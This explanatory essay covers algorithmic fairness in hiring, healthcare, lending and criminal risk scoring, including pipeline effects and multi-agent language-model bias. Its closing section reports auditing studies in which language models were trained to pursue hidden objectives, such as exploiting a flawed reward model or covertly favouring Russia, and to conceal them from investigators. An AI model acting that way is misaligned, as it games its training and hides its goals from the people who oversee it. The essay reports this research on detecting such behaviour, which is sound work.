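Dwork and Ilvento first consider separate tasks that compete for the same person. Suppose a recruiter and a seller of household goods both want the only advertising space on a web page. Ana and Ben are equally qualified for the job, so the recruiter bids for each of them with probability 0.8. Ana is much more likely than Ben to buy household goods, so the seller bids for her with probability 0.7 and for him with probability 0.2. Each advertiser treats people fairly for its own purpose. But if the seller wins whenever both bid, Ana sees the job advertisement with probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and Ben with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

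Their first theorem is that, except in trivial cases, any two tasks have rules that are fair separately but unfair when the tasks compete, however the web page resolves ties. Other pairs of fair rules may remain fair in competition, but an auditor who found each advertiser fair could not conclude from that that Ana and Ben have equal chances.

The second theorem concerns someone who needs only one success, such as an applicant to several employers. Take two people whose distance is 0.1, and suppose every employer gives one of them a 20 percent chance and the other 10 percent, which is fair. After both apply to the same five employers, their chances of at least one offer are about 67 and 41 percent, so the difference has grown from 10 points to 26. Dwork and Ilvento prove that, again apart from trivial cases, some set of fair decision-makers will always have this effect. However, if everyone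 already has at least an even chance of one success, adding another fair decision-maker who gives everyone at least an even chance keeps the system fair.

Competition can also hide harm to part of a group. Suppose the seller of household goods bids heavily for new mothers, and the recruiter raises its bids for women after noticing that too few of them are seeing the job advertisement. The recruiter now reaches more women without children, but the seller still outbids it for mothers. Men and women may end up seeing the advertisement equally often, while mothers hardly see it at all. The recruiter may have no data on who is a parent, and collecting this data may be illegal.

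Dwork and Ilvento suggest, among other remedies, that the web page share the advertising space fairly by choosing one advertiser at random and letting only that advertiser decide whether to bid. If the two advertisers are equally likely to be chosen, Ana and Ben would each see the job advertisement with a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Neither advertiser has to change or reveal its rule, but the space will go unused more often.

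When an employer has a fixed number of places to fill, the order in which it considers applicants matters, because friends of current staff tend to hear about jobs first. The employer can consider applicants in random order, apply a fair rule to each, and stop when the places are filled. If it runs short, it takes people from the end of the list. This method requires the employer to have all the applications, or at least to know how many there will be. Dwork and Ilvento prove that no fair method exists if the number is unknown and the order could be as unfavourable as possible.

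### When a later stage compares people with one another

Unfairness grows only gradually when successive fair stages judge each person independently. But when a later stage compares the people an earlier stage chose, two fair stages are enough to produce any degree of unfairness, as Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020) show in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*.

In the proof, a company divides all its applicants into teams and hires one team at random, with equal odds for every team. Each applicant has the same chance of a job, so the hiring is fair. The company then pays all its new hires a full bonus if they are from one particular team, and no bonus if they are from any other. Members of the same team always receive equal treatment, so the bonus rule is fair within every team. Yet one worker would get a full bonus if hired and an equally good worker would get none, only because the company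 put them on different teams.

More realistic policies have milder versions of the same fault. Dwork and colleagues give the example of Alice and Frank, who both score 0.8 on a 0-to-1 scale of qualifications. The company promotes one person from each team and must give similar teammates similar chances. Alice works with Eve, who also scores 0.8, and Bob, who scores 0.7. Frank's closest rival, George, scores 0.6. Alice has a 35 percent chance of promotion, while Frank has a 57 percent chance. George has a 36 percent chance and Bob has 25 percent, even though George is less qualified.

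A company could produce this pattern with good intentions. It might put talented people from a minority on the same team so that they can support one another, where they would compete for a single promotion. Spreading them across teams would improve their chances of promotion, but it would lower their bonuses if the company pays everyone on a team the same bonus based on the team's average performance, because each would be the only strong member of a weak team.

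A malicious company could deliberately keep minority employees from being promoted and still pass an audit. It could put each minority employee on a team with a slightly better-qualified colleague from the majority. If only the best person on each team gets promoted, minority employees almost never will, yet an auditor who compared the average quality of the two groups' teams would find nothing wrong. Dwork and colleagues show that such teams are easy to compute in practice. They accept that testing hiring and promotion together would generally catch the unfairness, but object that such a test gives little guidance on how to design either stage, can miss some kinds of unfairness, and would require the company to settle its promotion policy before hiring anyone.

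Their alternative is to design the hiring stage so that it stays fair under a whole range of later policies. The people who design the hiring need to know only how differently a later policy could treat the same person on different teams. If promotion ignores teammates altogether, any fair hiring method will do. If swapping one team member for a similar person would barely change anyone's treatment, this procedure works:

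1. Give each applicant a probability, with similar probabilities for similar applicants.
2. Toss a coin for each applicant, weighted by that probability, and keep those who come up heads.
3. If there are at least as many people as places, choose among them at random. Otherwise start again.

Another method suits policies that consider only the mix of qualifications on a team. The company decides how many people to take from each level of qualification, roughly in proportion to that level's share of the applicants, and uses a fair method to choose within each level. Some later policies are so erratic that no hiring method can compensate for them.

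Applying this result requires much less transparency than publishing a model. The managers who decide promotions would have to commit to a limit on how much their decisions depend on a person's teammates, and tell the people who design the hiring process what that limit is. But all of these guarantees rely on D, the measure of how similar two applicants are, and companies rarely have an agreed one. If D undervalues people with career gaps, a system can satisfy every theorem and still be biased.

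### Bias in chains and teams of models

The theorems establish what can happen. Experiments on how often it does happen are recent, and most use language models in laboratory tasks.

Hopkins and colleagues prove that adapting a fair base model can undo its fairness, so products built on it may not be fair. They also trained more than 10,000 image classifiers to tell land birds from water birds, treating the picture's background as the trait that should not matter. The more strongly they had imposed fairness on the base model, the more accuracy the adapted models lost for a given level of fairness. Classifying birds is very different from assessing job applications, but the proof does not depend on the bird experiments. A vendor that relies on the developer's fairness report is relying on tests of the base model, not of the adapted model it sells.

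Small biases can also build up when language models pass written work to one another. Li, Gao and Wang (2026), in *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, adapted 70 scenarios from an Anthropic discrimination test so that a model must divide 100 percent of probability among three people who differ in age, gender and race. They linked four copies of a model in a chain, and each copy read the reasoning of those before it. For all eight models they tried, the split became more uneven along the chain. In their illustration, a split of 60, 20 and 20 becomes 70, 20 and 10. Giving the copies different professions or tasks did not stop the trend. A copy assigned to reflect on the earlier answers reduced it for some models, but only until the next step.

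Li and colleagues count any departure from an equal split as bias, including departures that might be justified because one of the three people has a better claim. They report that the models consistently favoured younger people, women and Black people. The models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, were already dated when the paper appeared.

In *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), at a research lab owned by Visa, used outcomes closer to real lending. Teams of three models discussed whether a person earned more than $50,000 or would default on a loan. The researchers measured bias in several ways, including the gap between a system's accuracy for men and for women. Three of the teams that judged income show how poorly the members' gaps predict the team's. Each team has two figures, one for each discussion format.

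| Team | Members' own gaps | Team's gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Nemo | 0.109, 0.108, 0.115 | 0.133, 0.136 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-4.1 | 0.095, 0.108, 0.109 | 0.092, 0.077 |
| GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.109, 0.158, 0.080 | 0.080, 0.099 |

After discussion, the top team did worse than every one of its members, while the middle team did better than every one of its own. Across all the simulations, working in teams typically reduced bias slightly on most measures. The danger is in the exceptions, where bias rose by up to ten times. These results should be read with some caution because the income test used 488 people, so a change of 0.02 in the gap reflects a handful of answers. A tenfold increase is also easier to reach when the original gap is tiny.

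In *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), researchers deliberately exposed some models in a pipeline to bias. Exposing several models produced more bias in the final result than exposing any one. Some pipelines reduced the bias by falling back on the predictions of a conventional machine learning model. This worked less well when every language model had been exposed, because their predictions differed from the conventional model's more often, and the conflicting predictions went to a judge that was also biased.

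A group of models can reverse its members' individual preferences. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) describes populations of 24 models that had to agree on one of two words. Some groups of individually neutral models consistently settled on the same word, and others agreed on the word their members had at first disfavoured. The reversal shows that testing models individually can mispredict even the direction of a group's bias, although a preference between words is not discrimination.

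Madigan and colleagues conclude that a company should test the whole team of models before using it. That is feasible for one team, but the ten models in their study could form 120 teams of three, of which they tested 12 on income and 8 on credit. If the company replaces one model with a newer version, the old results may not apply to the new team.

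## How bias escapes notice

Complexity makes bias harder to trace, but people can also overlook it in a simple system, or in one whose maker publishes test results. A feature may stand in for sex or race. The builders may have trained the model to predict the wrong thing. An auditor may report an average that hides a difference between groups, or choose a measure of fairness that the system happens to satisfy. All of these have happened in real systems, and being able to read the model would have helped mainly with finding features that stand in for sex or race.

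### Words that reveal an applicant's sex

A company that wants to avoid discriminating by sex might delete sex from its data. Researchers call this "fairness through unawareness", and it fails when the remaining features reveal a person's sex.

Amazon began building software to rate CVs in 2014. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, draws on the accounts of five anonymous people familiar with the project. A team in Edinburgh built 500 models for particular job functions and locations, and trained each to recognize about 50,000 terms from past applicants' CVs. The software gave candidates one to five stars. By 2015, the company had realized that the software did not treat men and women alike for technical jobs. It marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's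 colleges.

Anyone with access to a simple word-based model could look up "women's", just as Burrell looked up "Nigeria" in her spam filter. Other proxies are harder to guess. Amazon's models favoured verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured", and few people would think to check those among 50,000 terms in each of 500 models.

A more thorough check tests how well the features together predict sex. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, train a second model to guess the protected attribute from all the other features. The model scores 0.5 if it does no better than chance and 1 if the other features reveal the attribute completely. This would catch a set of verbs that each reveal little but together reveal a lot. However, the check requires a record of applicants' sex, which a company that chose unawareness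 has thrown away.

Proxies do the most damage when the outcomes in the training data are unfair. Ceccon and colleagues altered the training data in seven datasets, on subjects such as income, credit and medical images, in controlled ways. They removed some or all of the disadvantaged group's records, changed some of that group's good outcomes to bad ones, or made the proxies stronger or weaker. They then tested the models on unaltered data. Removing records did less harm than researchers usually assume, while strong proxies combined with falsified outcomes could do far more.

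Suppose that, in the case of the dispatcher tool, the old recruiters turned away half the women they should have hired. A model with no feature related to sex cannot distinguish the applicants they treated unfairly, so it gives everyone a slightly lower score. A model with a feature for career gaps can apply most of the reduction to women.

Dastin attributes Amazon's problem to most of the past CVs coming from men. That alone would not be enough, because the word "women's" would not have predicted who was hired if recruiters had hired the same share of women as of men. The word would count against an applicant if recruiters had favoured men, or if the models scored applicants by their resemblance to a mostly male group. Dastin does not report which outcome Amazon trained the models to predict.

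Amazon edited the models to ignore the terms it had found, but they could still have relied on other proxies. The company disbanded the team by the start of 2017, both because of the bias and because the software recommended unqualified people, with almost random results. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

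The public learned of this in October 2018, about three years after the company did. An applicant could hardly have found out sooner, because no one can tell from one rejection how the software treats women in general. Critics of such software, including a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, told Dastin that candidates might never know an employer was using it.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

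Many US hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra attention from nurses and doctors. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to find the patients who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one such product, a widely used commercial one, at a large academic hospital. The software gave each patient a risk score. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The software used information such as age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs, but its makers had deliberately left out race.

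The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with their medical records. Among patients at the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients averaged 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same scores. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

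The bias arose because the makers trained the software to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the following year. Cost seems a reasonable target because sick people usually cost more, but Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. Whatever the reasons, software that predicts costs accurately will, on average, give Black patients lower scores than equally ill White patients.

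An auditor who checked the software against the costs it was built to predict would have found almost nothing wrong. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5 percent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. A score is calibrated when people with the same score have the same average outcome, whichever group they belong to. This one was roughly calibrated for cost but badly calibrated for illness.

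People in the industry also knew that the target was cost. The Society of Actuaries had evaluated ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted costs, so disclosing the target would have told specialists nothing new. The researchers found the bias because they could link each score to diagnoses and laboratory results. They also needed to know the target to explain the bias, and they point out that outsiders without such access can document a disparity but have to guess at its cause.

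To see how much the target mattered, they trained three models on the same hospital's data, changing only what each predicted. The table describes the patients each model placed in its top 3 percent.

| Target | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
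| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A developer could defend any of the three as a measure of who needs help, but the third puts nearly twice as many Black patients in the top group as the first.

Doctors who reviewed the scores corrected little of the bias. Among the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. That figure would have been 18.3 percent if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9 percent if it had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level.

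When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. They did not add race to the features or change the training method.

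### Averages that cancel out

A correct table of selection rates can still hide a difference between groups if it combines too many decisions. For example, a vendor's software might screen people for warehouse and finance jobs, with 100 applicants from each of two groups for each job.

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 70 of 100 (70%) | 80 of 100 (80%) | 0.88 | 1.63 |
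| Finance | 50 of 100 (50%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 0.60 | 2.89 |
| Both jobs pooled | 120 of 200 (60%) | 110 of 200 (55%) | 0.92 | 1.01 |

The pooled ratio of 0.92 is above 0.8, but the ratio in finance is 0.60. Group B's advantage in the warehouse doesn't help its members who apply to be financial analysts.

The last column tests whether a difference could easily be due to chance. If s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups together, then

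z = (s₁ − s₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

For finance, p is 0.4, the square root is 0.069, and z is 0.20/0.069, or 2.89. Statisticians usually call a difference significant if z is at least 1.96, because chance alone would produce a difference that large, in either direction, only about 5 percent of the time. The finance job therefore meets both conditions for adverse impact, while the pooled figures meet neither.

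Auditors have good reason to pool results, because real differences are hard to confirm in small samples. If only 20 people from each group had applied for the finance job, and the software had selected 10 and 6 of them, the ratio would still be 0.60 but z would be only 1.29. Pooling makes the sample larger, but it measures how the vendor's models treat applicants on average rather than how each job's model treats them.

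### Four million applications through one vendor

The same thing happened on a large scale at pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications made through the company between December 2018 and December 2022. They came from 3.4 million people and were for 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

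Applicants play 12 or 16 games designed to measure traits such as attention to risk, altruism and speed of thought. Pymetrics builds a model for a position by comparing how at least 50 of the employer's current staff in that role play the games with how random people from its database play them. The model scores each applicant between 0 and 1 and recommends those who score above 0.5. The employer makes the final decision, but positions attract an average of 2,404 applications, so recruiters are unlikely to consider anyone the model doesn't recommend.

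Researchers at pymetrics had previously pooled results across positions and found no difference large enough to prompt scrutiny under US standards. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled theirs. The models recommended 58.3 percent of White applicants, 56.8 percent of Hispanic, 53.3 percent of Asian and 52.5 percent of Black applicants. The rate for Black applicants was 0.90 times the rate for White applicants.

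The researchers then tested each position separately, as the federal guidelines on hiring prescribe. Only 772 positions had enough information on race to test for adverse impact on Black applicants. With so many tests, some positions will fail by chance, so the researchers applied a standard correction that aims to keep false alarms to 5 percent of the positions flagged. After the correction, 82 positions (10.6 percent) showed adverse impact on Black applicants, down from 136 (17.6 percent) before it.

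The affected positions were popular, receiving 25.9 percent of all applications from Black people, and 30.7 percent of Black applicants applied to at least one. The 5.3 percent of tested positions with adverse impact on Asian applicants received 14.7 percent of their applications. If the models for these positions had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the same rate as the most favoured group, another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have gone forward.

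Pooling results by type of work would also have hidden most of the adverse impact. In computing and mathematical jobs, the average ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the threshold for adverse impact, but 8 of the 48 positions had adverse impact. New York City's rules for hiring audits include a worked example that appears to merge data from different positions and different employers.

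The vendor had been trying to prevent this. In a white paper, pymetrics (2023) stated that it removed bias from every algorithm before use and checked the models frequently afterwards. Outside researchers paid by pymetrics had inspected seven models and confirmed that the company constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. One possible explanation for the difference is that a model can pass a test on the people a vendor has on file and fail with the people who apply for a particular job. pymetrics notes in the white paper that the applicant pool can strongly affect the results.

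The games never ask for a name, and the models do not use race. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, guessed in an interview with Smith (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy. One game measures appetite for risk by having people pop balloons, and someone who has been poor may play it differently from someone who has not. She also suspected that the staff whom employers supplied as examples were not very diverse, in which case training could penalize styles of play merely because they were uncommon among existing employees. Bana stressed that the study has no causal evidence for either idea.

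Nearly 60 percent of applicants have no race on record. Bommasani and colleagues expect this to make their figures too low, since they could not count affected applicants who left the question blank and could not test positions where too few applicants answered. The number of people affected is probably too low, but this is less certain for the percentages, because applicants who disclose their race may differ from those who do not. The data are also international, with London the most common city among applicants, so US discrimination law would not cover all the positions that failed its test.

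Adverse impact also does not prove bias in the sense of an unjustified difference. The researchers had no measure of how well applicants would have done the jobs, and could not tell whether a fairer model would have served the employers equally well. They went further in Stanford HAI's public summary, *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, writing that such tools "increase racial bias". The study cannot establish an increase because it has no comparison with what the same employers would have done without the software.

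Outsiders could not have carried out this analysis without the company's help. Vendors seldom explain how they try to remove bias, according to Brookings' *Challenges for mitigating bias in algorithmic hiring*, which drew on a study of 18 vendors. For this analysis, pymetrics volunteered its data under an agreement that gave it 30 days to review each publication and remove confidential information, but did not let it veto the findings. Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond when Lichtenberg asked for comment for *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (2026). Bommasani and colleagues worry that their results will discourage other vendors from sharing data, and suggest that legislators consider requiring vendors to give researchers access.

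### People whom every model rejects

Because the records covered each person's applications to different employers, the researchers could also look for people who were turned down everywhere. Among those who applied to four positions, 10 percent received no recommendations. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten, and 4 percent of them, about 21 people, received none.

Some people would be rejected every time even if the decisions were unrelated. The average position rejected 41.8 percent of applicants, so at that rate a person who applied to four positions would have about a 3 percent chance (0.418⁴) of being rejected by all of them if the decisions were independent. In a more careful comparison using each position's rejection rate, Bommasani and colleagues found more people with no recommendations than chance would predict, regardless of how many applications people had made.

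Pymetrics stores an applicant's game results and reuses them in later applications for up to 330 days. Different companies also shared 42 of the models. Someone who applies to two companies with the same model gets the same score twice, but probably believes that the two employers considered them separately.

The pattern might instead reflect real differences in ability, since several good judges could all reject the same weak candidate. The researchers compared their results with an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. The rejections in that experiment matched what chance would predict. But the economists had designed the applications to be about equally appealing, which removed most of the differences in ability that could lead employers to agree. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of sharing a vendor from that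 of applicants' abilities.

A simulation gives some evidence that these people were not hopeless candidates. The researchers had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through 495 models, including those for jobs they had never applied for. Each of the 939 people with usable results got recommendations from at least 52 models. But when the researchers limited each person to jobs connected to their actual applications through shared applicants, a person needed 25 applications to bring the chance of total rejection below 0.1 percent. If the models had been independent, 10 would have been enough.

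No employer could have noticed this from its own records, which contain only its own rejections. The applicants knew about all of their rejections, but not that one company's software had produced them. Only the vendor had all of this information, and it had no obligation to examine it.

### Whether employers will keep testing

Fewer employers may now run even a pooled test. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination, has long covered disparate impact, in which a seemingly neutral practice has an unequal effect that is unjustified or avoidable. In a June 2026 opinion, the Justice Department called the federal guidelines on disparate impact unconstitutional, arguing that they pressured employers to discriminate by race to avoid liability. The plan to rescind the guidelines has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised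 To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, and the National Law Review gave January 2027 as the projected effective date.

The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) explains that the opinion does not amend Title VII and that people can still bring private claims or claims under state law. Employers are therefore in a difficult position, and Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion complicates their decisions about whether to keep testing for unintentional bias. An employer that stops testing would have no ratios to publish, whether pooled or not.

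### A tool that is fair by one measure and unfair by another

In 2016, people who had the same figures disagreed about whether COMPAS was biased. COMPAS, the secret tool that Rost used as an example of commercial opacity, scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. The news organization ProPublica obtained the 2013 and 2014 scores of people in Broward County, Florida, and checked who had reoffended within two years.

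ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to be labeled high-risk. Among people who did reoffend, Black defendants were about half as likely as White defendants to be labeled low-risk. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label meant the same thing for both groups, because about the same share of Black and White defendants who received one went on to reoffend.

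Both were right about the figures. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings were bound to occur together, using four quantities that anyone can calculate for each group:

- p is the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labelled high-risk who reoffend. Northpointe's defence was that this was equal.
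- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend but have a high-risk label.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people who reoffend but have a low-risk label.

They are related by the equation

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

This follows from counting people. The share of the group who reoffend and have a high-risk label is p × (1 − FNR). For each of them, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV people with the same label who do not reoffend. Multiplying these two quantities gives the share of the group who have a high-risk label but do not reoffend. Dividing that by 1 − p, the share who do not reoffend, gives the false positive rate.

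In the Broward data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of White defendants reoffended. A hypothetical tool assesses 1,000 people from each group, with a positive predictive value (PPV) of 60 percent and a false negative rate (FNR) of 40 percent for both groups. These two percentages are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 510 | 390 |
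| Do not reoffend | 490 | 610 |
| Labelled high-risk | 510 | 390 |
| Labelled high-risk and reoffend | 306 | 234 |
| Labelled high-risk but do not reoffend | 204 | 156 |
| False positive rate | 204/490 = 41.6% | 156/610 = 25.6% |

Defendants with the same risk label reoffend at the same rate in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in each. But among defendants who will not reoffend, Black defendants are much more likely to be labeled high-risk.

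The builders could equalize the false positive rates, but then the false negative rates or the PPVs would differ between the groups. If they reduced the false positive rate for Black defendants to 25.6 percent and kept the PPV at 60 percent, the equation gives a false negative rate of 63 percent, so the tool would miss a much larger share of Black reoffenders than of White ones. If they kept the false negative rate at 40 percent instead, the PPV would rise to 71 percent for Black defendants and stay at 60 percent for White defendants, so a judge would see the same high-risk label for two different levels of risk. The conflict disappears only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the tool produces no false positives.

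Critics also objected that ProPublica had set the cutoff for "high risk" too low, at a score of 4. Some preferred a cutoff of 7, but Chouldechova found that the false positive rates were still unequal at that score.

How much each error matters depends on what happens to people with a high-risk label. If a label adds a year to a sentence, the 16-percentage-point difference in the example means Black defendants who would not have reoffended serve almost two months longer on average than White defendants who also would not have reoffended. If the label instead brings help with staying out of trouble, as some tools are meant to do, people may be worse off when the tool misses them. Hiring tests are judged by another measure, the selection rate, which doesn't account for who is qualified. Chouldechova thinks equal rates of high-risk labels across groups would be hard to justify for predicting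 crime.

More data could correct some of the inputs. Ceccon and colleagues note that police attention to poorer neighbourhoods biases US crime data against Black people, so the recorded gap between 51 and 39 percent may not match the gap in actual offending. A perfect record of every offence would give the correct value of p for each group. But if those values still differed, the equation would still require a choice between equal error rates and labels that mean the same thing for everyone.

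Publishing COMPAS's formula would not have settled this either, since neither side used it in their calculations. It would help if a maker published the counts in the table for each group, including the people labelled low-risk. Anyone could then calculate all of these measures, even if the maker reported only the one that made its tool look fair. Readers would still have to decide how to weigh a person wrongly labelled dangerous against a crime the tool failed to predict.

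## Secrecy about what a system is meant to do

ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about whether COMPAS was fair, but both knew what it was supposed to predict. Outsiders often have to accept even a system's stated purpose without being able to verify it.

The dispatcher tool is advertised as a way to find the best applicants, but it may be meant to find people who will stay on low pay. Training may also have added something nobody planned, such as the penalty for career gaps. The tool's stated purpose, intended purpose and learned behaviour may therefore all differ. The stated purpose is in the advertisement, which anyone can read. Evidence of the intended purpose would be in emails, design documents and the choice of what the model had to predict. The learned behaviour appears in the model's decisions.

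When a system's intended purpose differs from its stated one, somebody knows and may have a reason to keep the intended purpose secret. By contrast, a model can learn something its builders did not want without anyone noticing, as apparently happened with Amazon's recruiting software.

### Discrimination disguised as a neutral model

Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, call deliberate discrimination hidden behind a data-driven model "masking". Suppose the delivery company's owner does not want to employ mothers. The owner can exclude them without adding a feature for sex. Knowing that the old recruiters avoided women with career gaps, the owner can insist on training the tool on those recruiters' decisions and describe them as examples of good hiring. Training will then produce the weight of −1.5.

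An honest builder who used the same records without thinking about them would get the same weight. Publishing the model would reveal the penalty, but not whether anyone intended it. To find out, an investigator would need to know what other records the owner could have used and why the owner rejected them.

A proxy can serve the same purpose. In *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*, Fagan gives the example of a lending algorithm that ignores race but rejects applicants for having attended a particular high school. A lender who chose that feature because of the race of the school's students could claim to be measuring the quality of applicants' education.

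Masking is probably not the main source of bias. In testimony to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, experts attributed much of the unequal impact in employment to unconscious bias, institutional routines and the lasting effects of past discrimination. *Data Mining and the Discourse on Discrimination* treats deliberate misuse as a legitimate worry, but locates the prejudice in the person using the model as a tool. Cases of masking would be hard to count, though, because successful masking looks unintentional.

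The owner's motive can matter in court, although it makes no difference to the women who miss out on a job. US law treats deliberate discrimination separately from disparate impact, and federal agencies have been withdrawing support for disparate-impact rules. If fewer cases are decided on unequal results, more will depend on what the builders intended, which is harder for an applicant to discover. Motive also affects what happens after someone finds the bias. The maker of the hospital software that predicted costs helped test a better target for it to predict, whereas an owner who wanted to exclude mothers would look for another proxy.

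### Emissions tests and chatbot instructions

Volkswagen misstated what the software in its diesel cars was meant to do. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the software could recognize an official emissions test and ran the full pollution controls only during one. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy without needing to see the code, but they had to put measuring equipment in the cars and test them outside the laboratory.

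As Kroll, Huey and colleagues explain in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), testing cannot establish what a program will do in situations nobody has tried, so it may miss some planted behaviours.

A company can change how its chatbot behaves without retraining it, by giving it written instructions that users normally do not see. In February 2025, users of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, discovered an instruction to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had added the instruction without approval, and the company removed it. In May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI attributed this to another unauthorized change and said it would publish Grok's instructions from then on.

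Publishing a system's instructions is an unusually easy kind of transparency, because the instructions are in plain English and a reader needs no technical skill to spot a political slant. However, readers have to trust that the published instructions are the ones in use, and the instructions do not reveal anything the company trained into the model itself.

### Looking for a planted objective

Researchers have planted hidden purposes in models' weights to test whether investigators could discover them. In an auditing game, one team trains a language model to pursue an objective and keep it secret, and other teams try to work out what it is. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a well-known game of this kind in 2025. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) reports that they used a flawed reward model, the program that scores a language model's answers during training. The language model's hidden objective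 was to exploit the scoring instead of giving good answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found it.

Four teams are too few to establish a reliable success rate, and each team can play only once because it then knows the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI agent took the place of the human teams. The agent could talk to the model, search its training data and use tools that read its activations. It found the objective in 13 percent of attempts and often failed because it fixed on an early guess. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the figure to 42 percent. The training data and the activation tools were key to winning. In one attempt, a tool suggested that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by talking to the model. These figures may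 be too high, because Anthropic also used this game while developing the agent.

A second agent held hundreds of conversations with test models and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, although a person had to review many transcripts to identify them. Researchers told a third agent which behaviour to look for, and it wrote tests that distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88 percent of attempts. The tasks were too different to compare strictly, but the results suggest that checking a specific suspicion is much easier than discovering an unknown purpose. An auditor of the dispatcher tool would benefit greatly from a tip that the company cares mostly about who will accept low pay.

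Sheshadri and colleagues tested many more models, 56 in all. They trained each model to have one of 14 behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions or a habit of self-promotion, and not to admit to it. There were four versions of each behaviour. The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the model being tested and change its instructions. In most trials the investigator also had one other tool. It made ten guesses at the end and succeeded if any of them was right.

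| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, and text the model wrote in response to many varied openings | 58.0% |
| Chat, and records of conversations held by another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat, and a tool that alters activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The most successful tool needed to send the model raw text, which users of an ordinary chatbot cannot do, but it did not look inside the model. Tools that read or altered activations helped with some models and hurt with others. The honesty tool often made models report faults they did not have, which led the investigator to pursue false leads. But access to activations sometimes helped a great deal. On one version of a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting, and in 14 of 16 with a tool that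 describes activations in words.

The investigator had to interpret evidence correctly as well as find it. One model became increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The investigator received summaries that described this directly, but mistook it for flattery.

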